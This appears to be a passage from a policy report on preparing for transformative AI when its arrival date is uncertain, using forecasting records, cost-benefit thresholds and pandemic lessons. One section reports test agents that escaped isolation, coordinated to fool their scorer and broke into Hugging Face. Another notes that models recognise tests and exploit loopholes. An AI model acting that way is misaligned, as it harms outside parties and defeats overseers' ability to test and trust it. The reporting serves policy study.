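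An AI warning that leads to effective safeguards could end up with the same reputation as the Y2K warnings, and the dispute would be harder to settle. Y2K had a known cause and a fixed date, and engineers could compare repaired systems with unrepaired ones. If governments slow AI development and no catastrophe follows, nobody will be able to observe what would have happened otherwise. Developers can still keep records of dangerous behaviour they find in tests and correct before release. Those records would show later critics that the safeguards had fixed real problems, though they wouldn't prove that a catastrophe had been coming.

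## The costs of complacency

A company that builds too many data centres loses money, but a country that is unprepared for a dangerous AI system may suffer harm it can't reverse. The argument that complacency is the worse error is based on how often AI has surprised forecasters, and on how long preparations take compared with the warning people are likely to get. It doesn't require transformative AI to arrive soon.

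### How well forecasters have done

People have predicted human-level AI too early since the field began. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. Hinton's forecast about radiologists is a later example. Other early experts were more cautious. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a 1972 poll in London in which most respondents thought human-level machine intelligence would take at least fifty years.

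Since 2016, researchers who publish at leading AI conferences have estimated in surveys when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| **2016** | 2061 |
| **2019** | 2060 |
| **2022** | 2060 |
| **2023** | 2047 |

The 2019 figure comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which defined the goal slightly differently. The others come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The forecast date hardly changed for six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in a single year. The 2019 survey had given some warning, because researchers had already moved their dates for nearer milestones earlier while leaving the distant date unchanged.

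Forecasters on the website Metaculus moved even further. In 2020 they thought general AI was about fifty years away. By April 2026 their median date was 2032, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026).

Nobody yet knows whether the new dates are more accurate than the old ones. The forecasts also depend heavily on the question. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the forecast date was 2116.

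Shorter-term forecasts are easier to check, and they have erred in both directions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 survey, also covered 32 narrow milestones. Respondents expected AI to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, and ChatGPT could do it in 2022. They also expected robots to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, but robots couldn't do so by then. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Forecasters with excellent records put the chance at 2.3%, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

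In these examples, people overestimated robots and underestimated software that writes and reasons. Complacency is therefore more dangerous with threats that need only software, such as hacking, than with those that need robots, such as the replacement of builders or nurses.

### From 2.5% to 41% in thirteen months

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement, and measures the share of results that people judge at least as good as a professional's. When Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for the new Fable model.

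Some of the rise to July came from better operating conditions. Agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised their work until it approved the result. But an employer could provide all of these too, so the improvement is real for anyone who might use the agents.

A high score on the index doesn't mean the economy is about to change. Its projects come with a written brief and all the necessary files, whereas much of an ordinary job is working out what needs doing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* notes that tests of remote work give very different results depending on the tasks.

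Somebody also has to check the AI's work. Suppose a project takes a professional ten hours, and checking the AI's attempt takes one. If 2.5% of attempts succeed, trying the AI first takes 1 + 0.975 × 10 = 10.75 hours on average, which is longer than not using it. At 15.8% the average is 9.4 hours, and at 41.3% it is 6.9. AI can therefore improve for years without saving employers any time, then quickly start saving them a lot. Windfall Trust mentions a theory that automation will come later but faster than expected. If that is right, weak economic effects today are poor evidence of how much time is left.

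### Preparations that take years

Waiting for clear evidence is safe only if the evidence arrives early enough. If preparing takes five years and the evidence comes two years before the danger, a government that waits will be unprotected for three years. If the evidence comes six years ahead, waiting costs nothing. Several important preparations are slow:

- **Testing.** Britain announced an AI taskforce in April 2023, and its successor published its first test results in May 2024. That was quick, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists secure facilities for testing as a subject for research.
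- **Secure data centres.** Even the leading companies were still years from adequate protection against state hackers in RAND's 2024 study.
- **Trained officials.** A government that recruits graduates this year may not have experienced inspectors until about 2030.
- **Law.** The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The act came into force in August 2024, and the Commission could enforce its rules on general-purpose models only from August 2026.

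If a government had decided in October 2025 to start preparing once the Remote Labor Index reached 10%, it would have started in July 2026, four months before the score passed 40%. It could not have finished any of the four preparations in that time.

Acting early also has dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks comes slowly. Governments that act too soon may get stuck with measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The EU's AI Act illustrates both problems. The Commission wrote its proposal before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. If the EU had waited for ChatGPT before starting, the law would have come even later.

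Evidence from safety tests is also getting harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. But analysts who treat a lack of evidence as a sign of hidden danger, as American analysts did with the missile gap, can justify almost anything. Better tests could resolve this difficulty, but they take time to develop.

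### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a hacking test that mistakenly included some impossible tasks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. They used the messages mainly to look for ways to fool the automatic scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the scorer worked.

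The incident is better evidence about preparedness than about when transformative AI will arrive. The agents could communicate because OpenAI relied on a tool that wasn't designed to keep its users apart, an ordinary security weakness that the company could have fixed without any forecast of AGI. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype not intended for release, so a law requiring safety tests only before release would not have covered it.

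The investigation was improvised too. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, at the company's invitation. They had over a thousand very long transcripts to examine, and gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though METR says any other removals important to the conclusions are noted in the report. METR also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about the text.

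The report came out on August 26, more than six weeks after the attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything. In an essay for Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one. OpenAI gave the investigators unusually good access, which METR considers an excellent precedent, but a company with more to hide could choose not to invite anyone.

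### How much to spend on safety

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has tried to calculate how much a country should spend to make human extinction from AI less likely. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts with a simple relation:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*.

Here *s* is the share of GDP to spend each year, *δ* is the probability of extinction, and *η* is the percentage by which that probability falls when spending rises by 1%. *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 times the average American's annual consumption. If *δ* is 1% and *η* is 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

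The full model lets the effect of spending shrink as spending grows. In the baseline, the danger comes once, in ten years' time. Let *δ*₀ be the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* the fraction of it that spending could ever remove, *ξ* the fraction of that removable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate, and *T* the number of years until the danger. Roughly,

*s* ≈ *φδ*₀*V* − 1 / (*ξT*).

*V* is now about 120, because people will be ten years older by then and value the future slightly less than the present. With *δ*₀ at 1%, and *φ* and *ξ* both at 0.5, the approximation gives 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, or 40% of GDP. It fails at such high levels of spending, because each extra dollar removes less risk and means giving up consumption that people value more. The exact answer is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For the United States today, that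 is more than $5 trillion a year.

Jones then changes one input at a time:

| Input | Baseline | Spending with a lower value | Spending with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk with no spending** | 1% | 8.3% of GDP (at 0.5%) | 23.2% (at 2%) |
| **Share of risk that money can remove** | 50% | 5.9% (at 20%) | 20.8% (at 80%) |
| **Share of removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates** | 50% | 7.2% (at 20%) | 12.5% (at 80%) |
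| **Value of a life** | $10 million | 8.3% (at $5 million) | 20.2% (at $15 million) |
| **Years until the danger** | 10 | 16.9% (at 5) | 10.2% (at 20) |

The answer depends most on the size of the risk and the share of it that spending can remove, each of which moves the answer by about 15 percentage points. The baseline counts only people alive now. Including one future generation of the same size raises the baseline answer to 29.5%.

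If the danger is twenty years away, the country should spend less each year than if it were closer, but more in total, about twice its annual GDP. Someone who accepts the other inputs therefore can't justify doing nothing on the grounds that the danger is far off.

A sceptic about the risk can, however, justify spending nothing. In Jones's baseline, where the risk is 1%, the first dollar of spending brings expected benefits worth about three dollars. If the risk is 0.1%, it brings only 30 cents' worth, which is less than the dollar spent. Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs chosen at random from plausible ranges. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

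The weakest input is the effect of the money, because nobody knows what $5 trillion a year would achieve and there aren't nearly enough trained researchers to use it. The calculation is more convincing as an argument that present spending is too low. Coefficient Giving granted $157 million for technical AI safety in 2025, which is about 0.0005% of American GDP. Companies and governments spend money on safety too, but few people would claim that the total is close to 1%.

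Jones assumes that somebody will build advanced AI, while Growiec and Prettner also ask whether a society should want it. They imagine a planner who weighs enormous economic growth against the chance that AI takes over and humanity dies out. The planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction, and might prefer not to build transformative AI if that chance can't be eliminated. That preference can reverse only if there is no limit to how much better off extra wealth can make people, because vast riches could then outweigh the danger. Even then, the planner would pay a lot for safety.

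Neither argument depends on the trillions of people who might live in the distant future. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley think governments should avoid basing policy on those people's interests, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by everyone alive today. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. But that analysis must count the harm a safety measure does as well as its price, and India's sterilisation campaign shows how large that harm can be.

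### Warnings before Covid-19

Before 2020, experts repeatedly warned governments about a pandemic. In 2016 an international commission convened by the US National Academy of Medicine recommended spending an extra $4.5 billion a year worldwide, about 65 cents per person, to prepare for one. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, set up by the World Bank and the World Health Organization, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people.

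Governments had also rehearsed for a pandemic. A British exercise in 2016 found that the country couldn't cope with a severe one. In 2019 the US government ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, in which a simulated flu virus from China killed 586,000 Americans while agencies argued over who was in charge. Yet the main federal grant for state and local health emergencies had fallen from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million. The national stockpile had handed out some 85 million high-filtration masks during the swine flu pandemic of 2009, and the government never fully replaced them. In early 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million, though a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion in a year.

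Covid-19 killed 1.3 million people in the United States and more than 7 million worldwide, by the figures Jones uses. The International Monetary Fund estimated in early 2022 that the world would lose $13.8 trillion of output by the end of 2024. Four years of the commission's extra spending would have come to $18 billion, which would have paid for itself if it had reduced that loss by 0.13%.

More money might not have been enough. In October 2019 an international index ranked the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic, and both went on to have high death rates. But American government scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses, and that early work clearly helped Moderna design a vaccine within days of seeing the new virus's genome.

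The comparison with AI is imperfect, because there had been four pandemics in the previous hundred or so years and there has never been an AI catastrophe. Hindsight also makes it easy to pick out the warning that came true. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine for the 2009 swine flu and used only about 6 million, and critics mocked the health minister for wasting money. The state's stock of masks then fell from more than a billion to about 117 million by early 2020, with no high-filtration masks left.

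### Both errors in one government

Complacency can lead to overreaction. In March 2020 many governments had too few tests and masks to find and isolate the sick, so they closed schools and businesses for everyone. South Korea had changed its laws after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, and approved a Covid-19 test in early February. It never ordered a nationwide lockdown. By the end of 2020 about 900 South Koreans had died of the disease, compared with about 350,000 people in the United States, which has roughly six times the population.

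*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) points out that American leaders could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions of 2011 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the worst outcomes. The Bush administration was unprepared for al-Qaeda, and after September 11 it invaded Iraq over weapons that didn't exist. Chorev and Predd want officials to prepare for an AI crisis whether or not they expect AI to advance quickly.

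One government can also make both errors about AI at once, because different officials act on different expectations. The Trump administration has kept a coal plant open and told the Pentagon to accept imperfect alignment, partly because it expects AI to be extremely valuable. Yet Congress has passed none of the main bills to regulate the most advanced AI. If another group of agents escaped and did more damage, officials without experienced inspectors might be unable to tell which systems were safe, and might order companies to shut them all down.

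## Choosing actions when the arrival date is unknown

A government that fears both false alarms and complacency has to decide how likely transformative AI must be before preparing for it. Doctors face a similar choice when deciding whether to treat a patient without a certain diagnosis. In the 1970s, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out a rule for doctors that also applies to AI.

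### How likely is likely enough

As before, *p* is the probability that transformative AI arrives in the period that matters. Let *F* be the cost of acting needlessly, and *M* the net loss avoided if AI does arrive, after subtracting what the action costs. Acting gains *M* with probability *p* and loses *F* with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worthwhile when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

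Suppose a government is considering training a team of AI inspectors, with an *F* of 1 and an *M* of 20. The threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. Moving the country's AI laboratories to guarded military sites might have an *F* of 50 and an *M* of 60, for a threshold of 50 ÷ 110, or about 45%.

Ord puts the chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years at about 20%, and Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI as good as top human experts is 2030. Their definitions differ, but if each applied the rule to his own forecast, both would train the inspectors and only Kokotajlo would move the laboratories. The same forecast can justify one action and rule out another, so nobody has to make a single decision about whether to "take AI seriously".

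The earlier condition for a preventive attack is a special case of this rule. If the attacker loses 20 by attacking and has a 50% chance of preventing a loss of 100, *F* is 20, *M* is 50 − 20 = 30, and the threshold is again 0.4.

Thresholds vary just as widely in medicine. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that doctors may treat malaria when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain before they give chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds that the threshold shifts if a patient minds the harms of treatment more than the harms of the disease.

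Politicians can do too little even when they believe the forecasts, because they have their own reasons to weigh the two sides unequally. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 410*, points out that a policymaker who averts an AI disaster gets little credit, since most people never knew of the danger and few of those who did believed in it. The drawbacks of acting are easier to see. Export controls anger a large industry, a new AI institute takes staff from other work, and a new law gives opponents something to attack for years. If an official bears all of *F* but gets credit for only a quarter of *M*, the threshold rises from 5% to 17% for the inspectors and from 45% to 77% for the laboratories.

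The probability and the loss also have to refer to the same event. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of arriving and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing a disaster, so the chance of disaster is 3%. A measure that would prevent the disaster has an *F* of 10 and an *M* of 1,000. The threshold is then about 1%, and the measure is worthwhile. Someone could instead use the 30% chance of arrival, but *M* would then have to be the average gain over all arrivals, including those without a disaster. That average is 91, which gives a threshold of about 10%, and the measure is still worthwhile. Someone who compared the 3% with the 10% would count the chance of disaster twice and wrongly reject the measure. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that doctors can double count in a similar way when they define a disease by the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent.

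### When it pays to wait

The rule treats the choice as now or never. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies choices that people can postpone but can't reverse, such as whether to build on wild land. Option value is what someone gains by keeping such a choice open until they know more. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that may contain valuable genetic information, which would be permanently lost if farmers cleared the trees.

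A university might face this problem if it expected AI to take over translation. Suppose closing its translation school saves 10 this year. If AI does take over, closing the school saves another 100 in later years. If it doesn't, the loss of the school costs 120, because the university can't rebuild it. With a 60% chance that AI takes over, closing now is worth

10 + 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 22.

*F* and *M* are both 110 here, so the threshold is 50% and the simple rule favours closing. But if the university will know in a year whether AI has taken over, it can wait and close only if it has. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60. The university should close at once only if it puts the chance that AI will take over above about 92%.

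Waiting helps only if the university learns something. If the future will be just as unclear next year, waiting gives up this year's saving of 10 for nothing. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that option value depends on expected learning and doesn't require anyone to dislike risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, ignored option value and used the average of the uncertain future benefits.

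Waiting can also do permanent damage, so option value doesn't always favour delay. The OECD's example is climate change, where a government can't recover money spent on cutting emissions but can't easily reverse the warming either. If a government waits to decide whether companies may publish a dangerous model, it can't recall copies already downloaded. Ord also doubts that waiting would teach governments much. He expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is almost here, when only blunt, hurried responses will be left.

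Option value is easy to overstate. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. With AI, too, a bad guess at *M* may do more damage than ignoring the value of waiting.

A firm can learn more from a small trial than from waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares three choices for a firm: deploy AI fully, run a pilot, or wait. A firm that deploys now builds its systems around today's AI and gets only part of the benefit of later progress. If AI's ability rises from 10 to 20 and the firm's systems capture 30% of the improvement, they reach only 13. A pilot costs less, and the staff learn to use AI while the firm remains free to buy the better version later or give up. But a company that dismisses its call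 centre staff at the start of a pilot has already committed itself to AI.

### Vast losses and reacting rivals

The rule gives little guidance when the loss is enormous and its probability is tiny. With an *F* of 1 and an *M* of one million, the threshold is about one in a million, and no evidence about AI can distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a hundred million. Opposite measures can also both pass the threshold. For example, a ban on publishing AI research might prevent a catastrophe by keeping dangerous methods secret, or cause one by leaving fewer people to find the faults.

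Ignoring the probabilities and choosing the action with the least bad worst outcome doesn't help if extinction is possible whichever action is chosen. It is more useful to ask whether there is evidence that a measure reduces the danger at all, and then whether the same money would reduce it more if spent differently. Jones's calculation of how much to spend on safety takes this approach.

The rule also assumes that acting doesn't change *p*. Suppose a country sees a 20% chance that a rival will get AGI first, which would mean a loss of 100. An emergency programme costs 5 and would reduce that loss to 60. If the rival doesn't react, the programme lowers the expected loss, including the programme's cost, from 20 to 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 17. But if the rival sees the programme and speeds up, raising its chance of getting AGI first to 30%, the expected loss is 5 + 0.3 × 60 = 23, and the country would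 have done better to do nothing. Its planners may not notice the mistake, because the rival's new effort will seem to confirm their fears.

### Which dates to plan for

Many people deal with uncertainty by planning for the most likely date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord illustrates the problem with Kokotajlo's forecast, which gives transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. Under this forecast, a government that planned only for the next term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one. A minister who hears that experts disagree may also feel free to believe whichever date is convenient, which Ord considers irresponsible.

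Ord wants governments, universities and charities to hedge more against early arrival. Because the world would be least prepared for it, he thinks they should give it somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early dates, by neglecting projects that take five years or more to produce results. He helped found one such project, Giving What We Can, in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income to good causes. It now has more than 10,000 members. When he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field in which hundreds of people now work.

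Ord picked these successes, so they don't show how often long projects fail. He guesses that someone whose best option would take five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time, after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first. He also advises against tailoring plans too closely to today's politics, since by 2035 there may be different leading companies, a different world order and much stronger public feeling about AI.

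The usual argument for giving near dates extra weight is that people can do more good if AI arrives soon. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* gives two reasons: fewer people would have had time to start working on AI safety, so each would matter more, and the near future is easier to predict, so they can plan better. This is an argument about leverage, meaning how much good an effort does if AI arrives on a given date. If early arrival has a 20% chance and late arrival 80%, an effort aimed at early arrival needs more than four times the leverage of one aimed at late arrival to be the better choice.

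Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that preparing for an early arrival may not always do more good than preparing for a later one. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good, and that likelihood may depend on when AI arrives. Its two authors each estimated the value of a future without a takeover if AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. They multiplied their guesses at the chances of avoiding several other failures, such as a handful of people seizing control of nearly all the world's resources. One author's estimates were 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and the other's were 0.044 and 0.068. By these figures, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

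Both authors scored 2045 no higher than 2027, mainly because they expect China's government to have more influence by 2045. The scores are weak evidence. The authors' scores for the same year differ almost fivefold, and both authors say they could easily have put 2027 first if they had repeated the exercise on another day.

Their advice depends on the kind of work people do. Researchers who could start work on takeover risk immediately should probably concentrate on near dates. Funders should plan for a date closer to 2035, because spending large sums well takes time and their resources may grow. The effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, a rate that would multiply its resources two to six times over eight years. People trying to improve what happens if there is no takeover, for example by preventing AI-assisted coups, should tentatively plan for dates ten or more years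 away.

Ord could accept most of this, since he also wants different people to prepare for different dates. The remaining dispute is over how many people should work on each. The leverage argument also applies only to people who can influence how AI turns out, so it gives a household no reason to plan its savings around an early date.

### Clark's two dilemmas

Advocates also have to choose which policies to press for. In *Import AI 405*, Clark (2025) wrote that he had so far supported only "no regret" policies, which would be useful whether powerful AI came in 2030 or 2040. They included independent testing, better data on AI's economic effects, investment in chip factories and electricity, and stronger security at AI companies. But he thought powerful AI would probably arrive during the current presidential term, perhaps as early as the end of 2026, and that these policies would almost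 certainly not be enough if it did.

He gave three examples of stronger policies that people might regret if AI came late:

- security so strict that it makes AI laboratories unpleasant to work in and slows research
- a legal requirement for outsiders to test models before release
- dramatic public demonstrations of how criminals could misuse AI

Companies might drop strict security after a few years because they find it tiresome. Mandatory testing could provoke opposition like that to SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, in 2024. Demonstrating how AI could be misused might give criminals ideas. If the misuse never happened, people might also ignore later warnings, though studies of false alarms have had mixed results on how often this occurs.

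Such a backlash adds to *F*. Suppose a testing law has an *F* of 5 and an *M* of 30, so the threshold is 14%. If passing the law too early also halves the chance of a later law worth 20, *F* rises to 15 and the threshold rises to 33%.

Clark's "no regret" policies can also cause regret. If the expected data centres never open, electricity customers may have to pay for the new power stations. Security is on both of his lists, which suggests that the choice is often how much to do. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would have to pay for strict security and mandatory tests, so his caution suits his company, though it may still be right. He didn't resolve the dilemma and called for wider discussion. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since written that safety advocates, including his company, concentrated on policies that keep options open, such as transparency laws and chip export controls,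 and that "these are not enough".

Clark's other dilemma is whether to tell leaders how powerful AI may become, since *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* found that leaders who expect more from AGI are more likely to attack. Experts could explain AGI's possible effects to them in depth, or mostly avoid the subject and hope that powerful AI brings stability when it arrives. Clark expects most people to think it's crazy not to inform leaders, but he doesn't think that settles the question. As a partial answer, he points to the hardened data centres that the paper proposes.

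If advisers keep quiet, leaders are left with the claims of company heads, who already say in public that AGI is near. What advisers say about the size of the advantage matters as much as what they say about the date. In the earlier example, the leader attacks if the rival's chances seem higher than 40%, so a briefing that raises the leader's estimate from 30% to 50% makes an attack look worthwhile. But if advisers also explain why nuclear weapons would still deter a rival with AGI, and the leader's estimate of the loss falls from 100 to 70, the threshold rises to 57% and the leader still holds back.

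### Policies for any date

Some policies may be worth having no matter when transformative AI arrives. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues looked for measures that target only AI development that could do serious and irreversible harm, and that don't slow the spread of existing AI. The measures also had to be cheap or useful even if the danger never appears, and they could not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that others could easily misuse.

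Even some of their proposals could cause regret. They want the United States to extend its lead over China so that it has more time to manage risks and a stronger position in negotiations. If China responded by speeding up, the United States could lose that extra time. The AI Futures Project, whose members include Kokotajlo, is more hesitant. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, it is entirely comfortable with only a few policies, including a congressional committee on AGI, a register of advanced chips, and equipment that would limit data centres to running finished models instead of training new ones.

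Resilience would reduce the damage from accidents and attacks whoever builds the most advanced AI. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that it can also help a country compete. Suppose one country gains 10 units a year from advanced AI and loses 4 to accidents, while another gets the same AI two years later but loses only 1 a year. The first country is 12 units ahead when the second starts, but the second gains 3 more each year and catches up four years later. The Rideout strategy relies on a similar idea. But Jackson's scenarios assume that AI brings large benefits and that countries survive the accidents, so they can't show that resilience would help against a system nobody can control. Governments also find it hard to tell how resilient they are before a crisis, as the pandemic rankings of 2019 showed.

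**Measurement** costs little compared with the decisions it could inform. Fist and colleagues want the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to have at least $84 million a year, about a ten-thousandth of what the country spends on data centres. But test scores depend heavily on how testers set up the AI. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 468* that the startup Intology gave Claude Opus 5 better software to work with and raised its score from 34.1% to 44.7% on PostTrainBench, which tests how well AI can improve another AI model. A government that had tested the model without that software would have underestimated what it could do. Measurement is also useful only if officials act on the results.

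**Triggered commitments** tie a burdensome action to an observed AI ability instead of a date. A company might promise to stop training a model if tests show that it can carry out serious cyberattacks alone. If AI never gains that ability, the company gives up almost nothing.

The benefit depends on the test. Take the plan to move AI laboratories to military sites, with an *F* of 50, an *M* of 60 and a 20% chance that AI arrives. Moving them now has an expected loss of 28. Suppose the government instead waits for a test that gives warning in time in 80% of the cases where AI is coming, and a false alarm in 10% of the others. The plan is then worth

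0.2 × 0.8 × 60 − 0.8 × 0.1 × 50 = 5.6.

If the test gives enough warning in only 30% of cases, the plan has an expected loss of 0.4, and the government would do better without the plan. Preparing the sites in advance would cost more, but it could shorten the move and make a late warning more useful. However, models that detect they are being tested may not show the ability that should trigger the warning, which is part of the evidence dilemma.

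A company can also drop the promise when keeping it becomes expensive, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. But OpenAI's pause over GPT-6 Astra suggests that such commitments sometimes work. Fist and colleagues want the government to set thresholds too, but crossing one would only make officials consider moving researchers and computing power away from the riskiest work. International triggers would need ways to check what each side's computers are doing, and Fist and colleagues say that, even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on that technology.

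Rivals may also wait for each other to stop. Clark describes *Racing to Ruin*, a model by researchers at MIT and Columbia in which two companies' work on AI could cause a disaster that ruins both. Each would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has. Faster detection makes it safer to stop first, because a sensible rival will soon notice and follow, but it also makes waiting for proof more attractive. When the companies trust each other moderately, a small increase in transparency can therefore undo an agreement to stop early, while a large increase can restore it. If they trust each other very little, they race until the disaster comes. A trigger for stopping is more likely to hold if each company already believes that the other will honour it and can quickly check whether it has.

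### Comparing typical actions

People who act on a belief about AI often leave other people's losses out of *F*. Suppose a company is considering a data centre with an *F* of 50 and an *M* of 60, but lenders and electricity customers would bear half of *F*. The company's own threshold is 25 ÷ 85, or 29%, but the threshold for everyone together is 45%. The table therefore includes effects on others, along with the loss from acting needlessly and whether the actor can undo the action. An action that does badly on all three needs the strongest evidence.

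| Typical action | Cost if AI comes late or never | Can the actor undo it? | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bombing a rival's data centres** | Deaths, and possibly a nuclear war | No | Kills people abroad and gives other states reason to arm |
| **Cutting a safety test from months to days** | Small if the model is weak, larger if it is already dangerous | Only if nobody has copied the model or suffered harm | Exposes users and encourages rivals to cut their own tests |
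| **Borrowing to build a data centre** | Debt, and chips that lose value quickly | Partly, by selling or reusing the building | Lenders, pension savers and electricity customers may share the losses |
| **Stopping pension payments** | Less money in old age | Partly, by saving much more later | Falls mainly on the saver's family |
| **Hiring no beginners** | Too few experienced staff some years later | Slowly, because training takes years | Young people lose a start, and other firms lose future recruits |
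| **Leaving climate change for AI to solve** | More warming | Mostly not | Harms people everywhere, including those not yet born |
| **Banning downloadable AI models by emergency order** | Lost research and competition | In law yes, but emergency powers tend to last | Restricts harmless users and gives the licensed companies more power |
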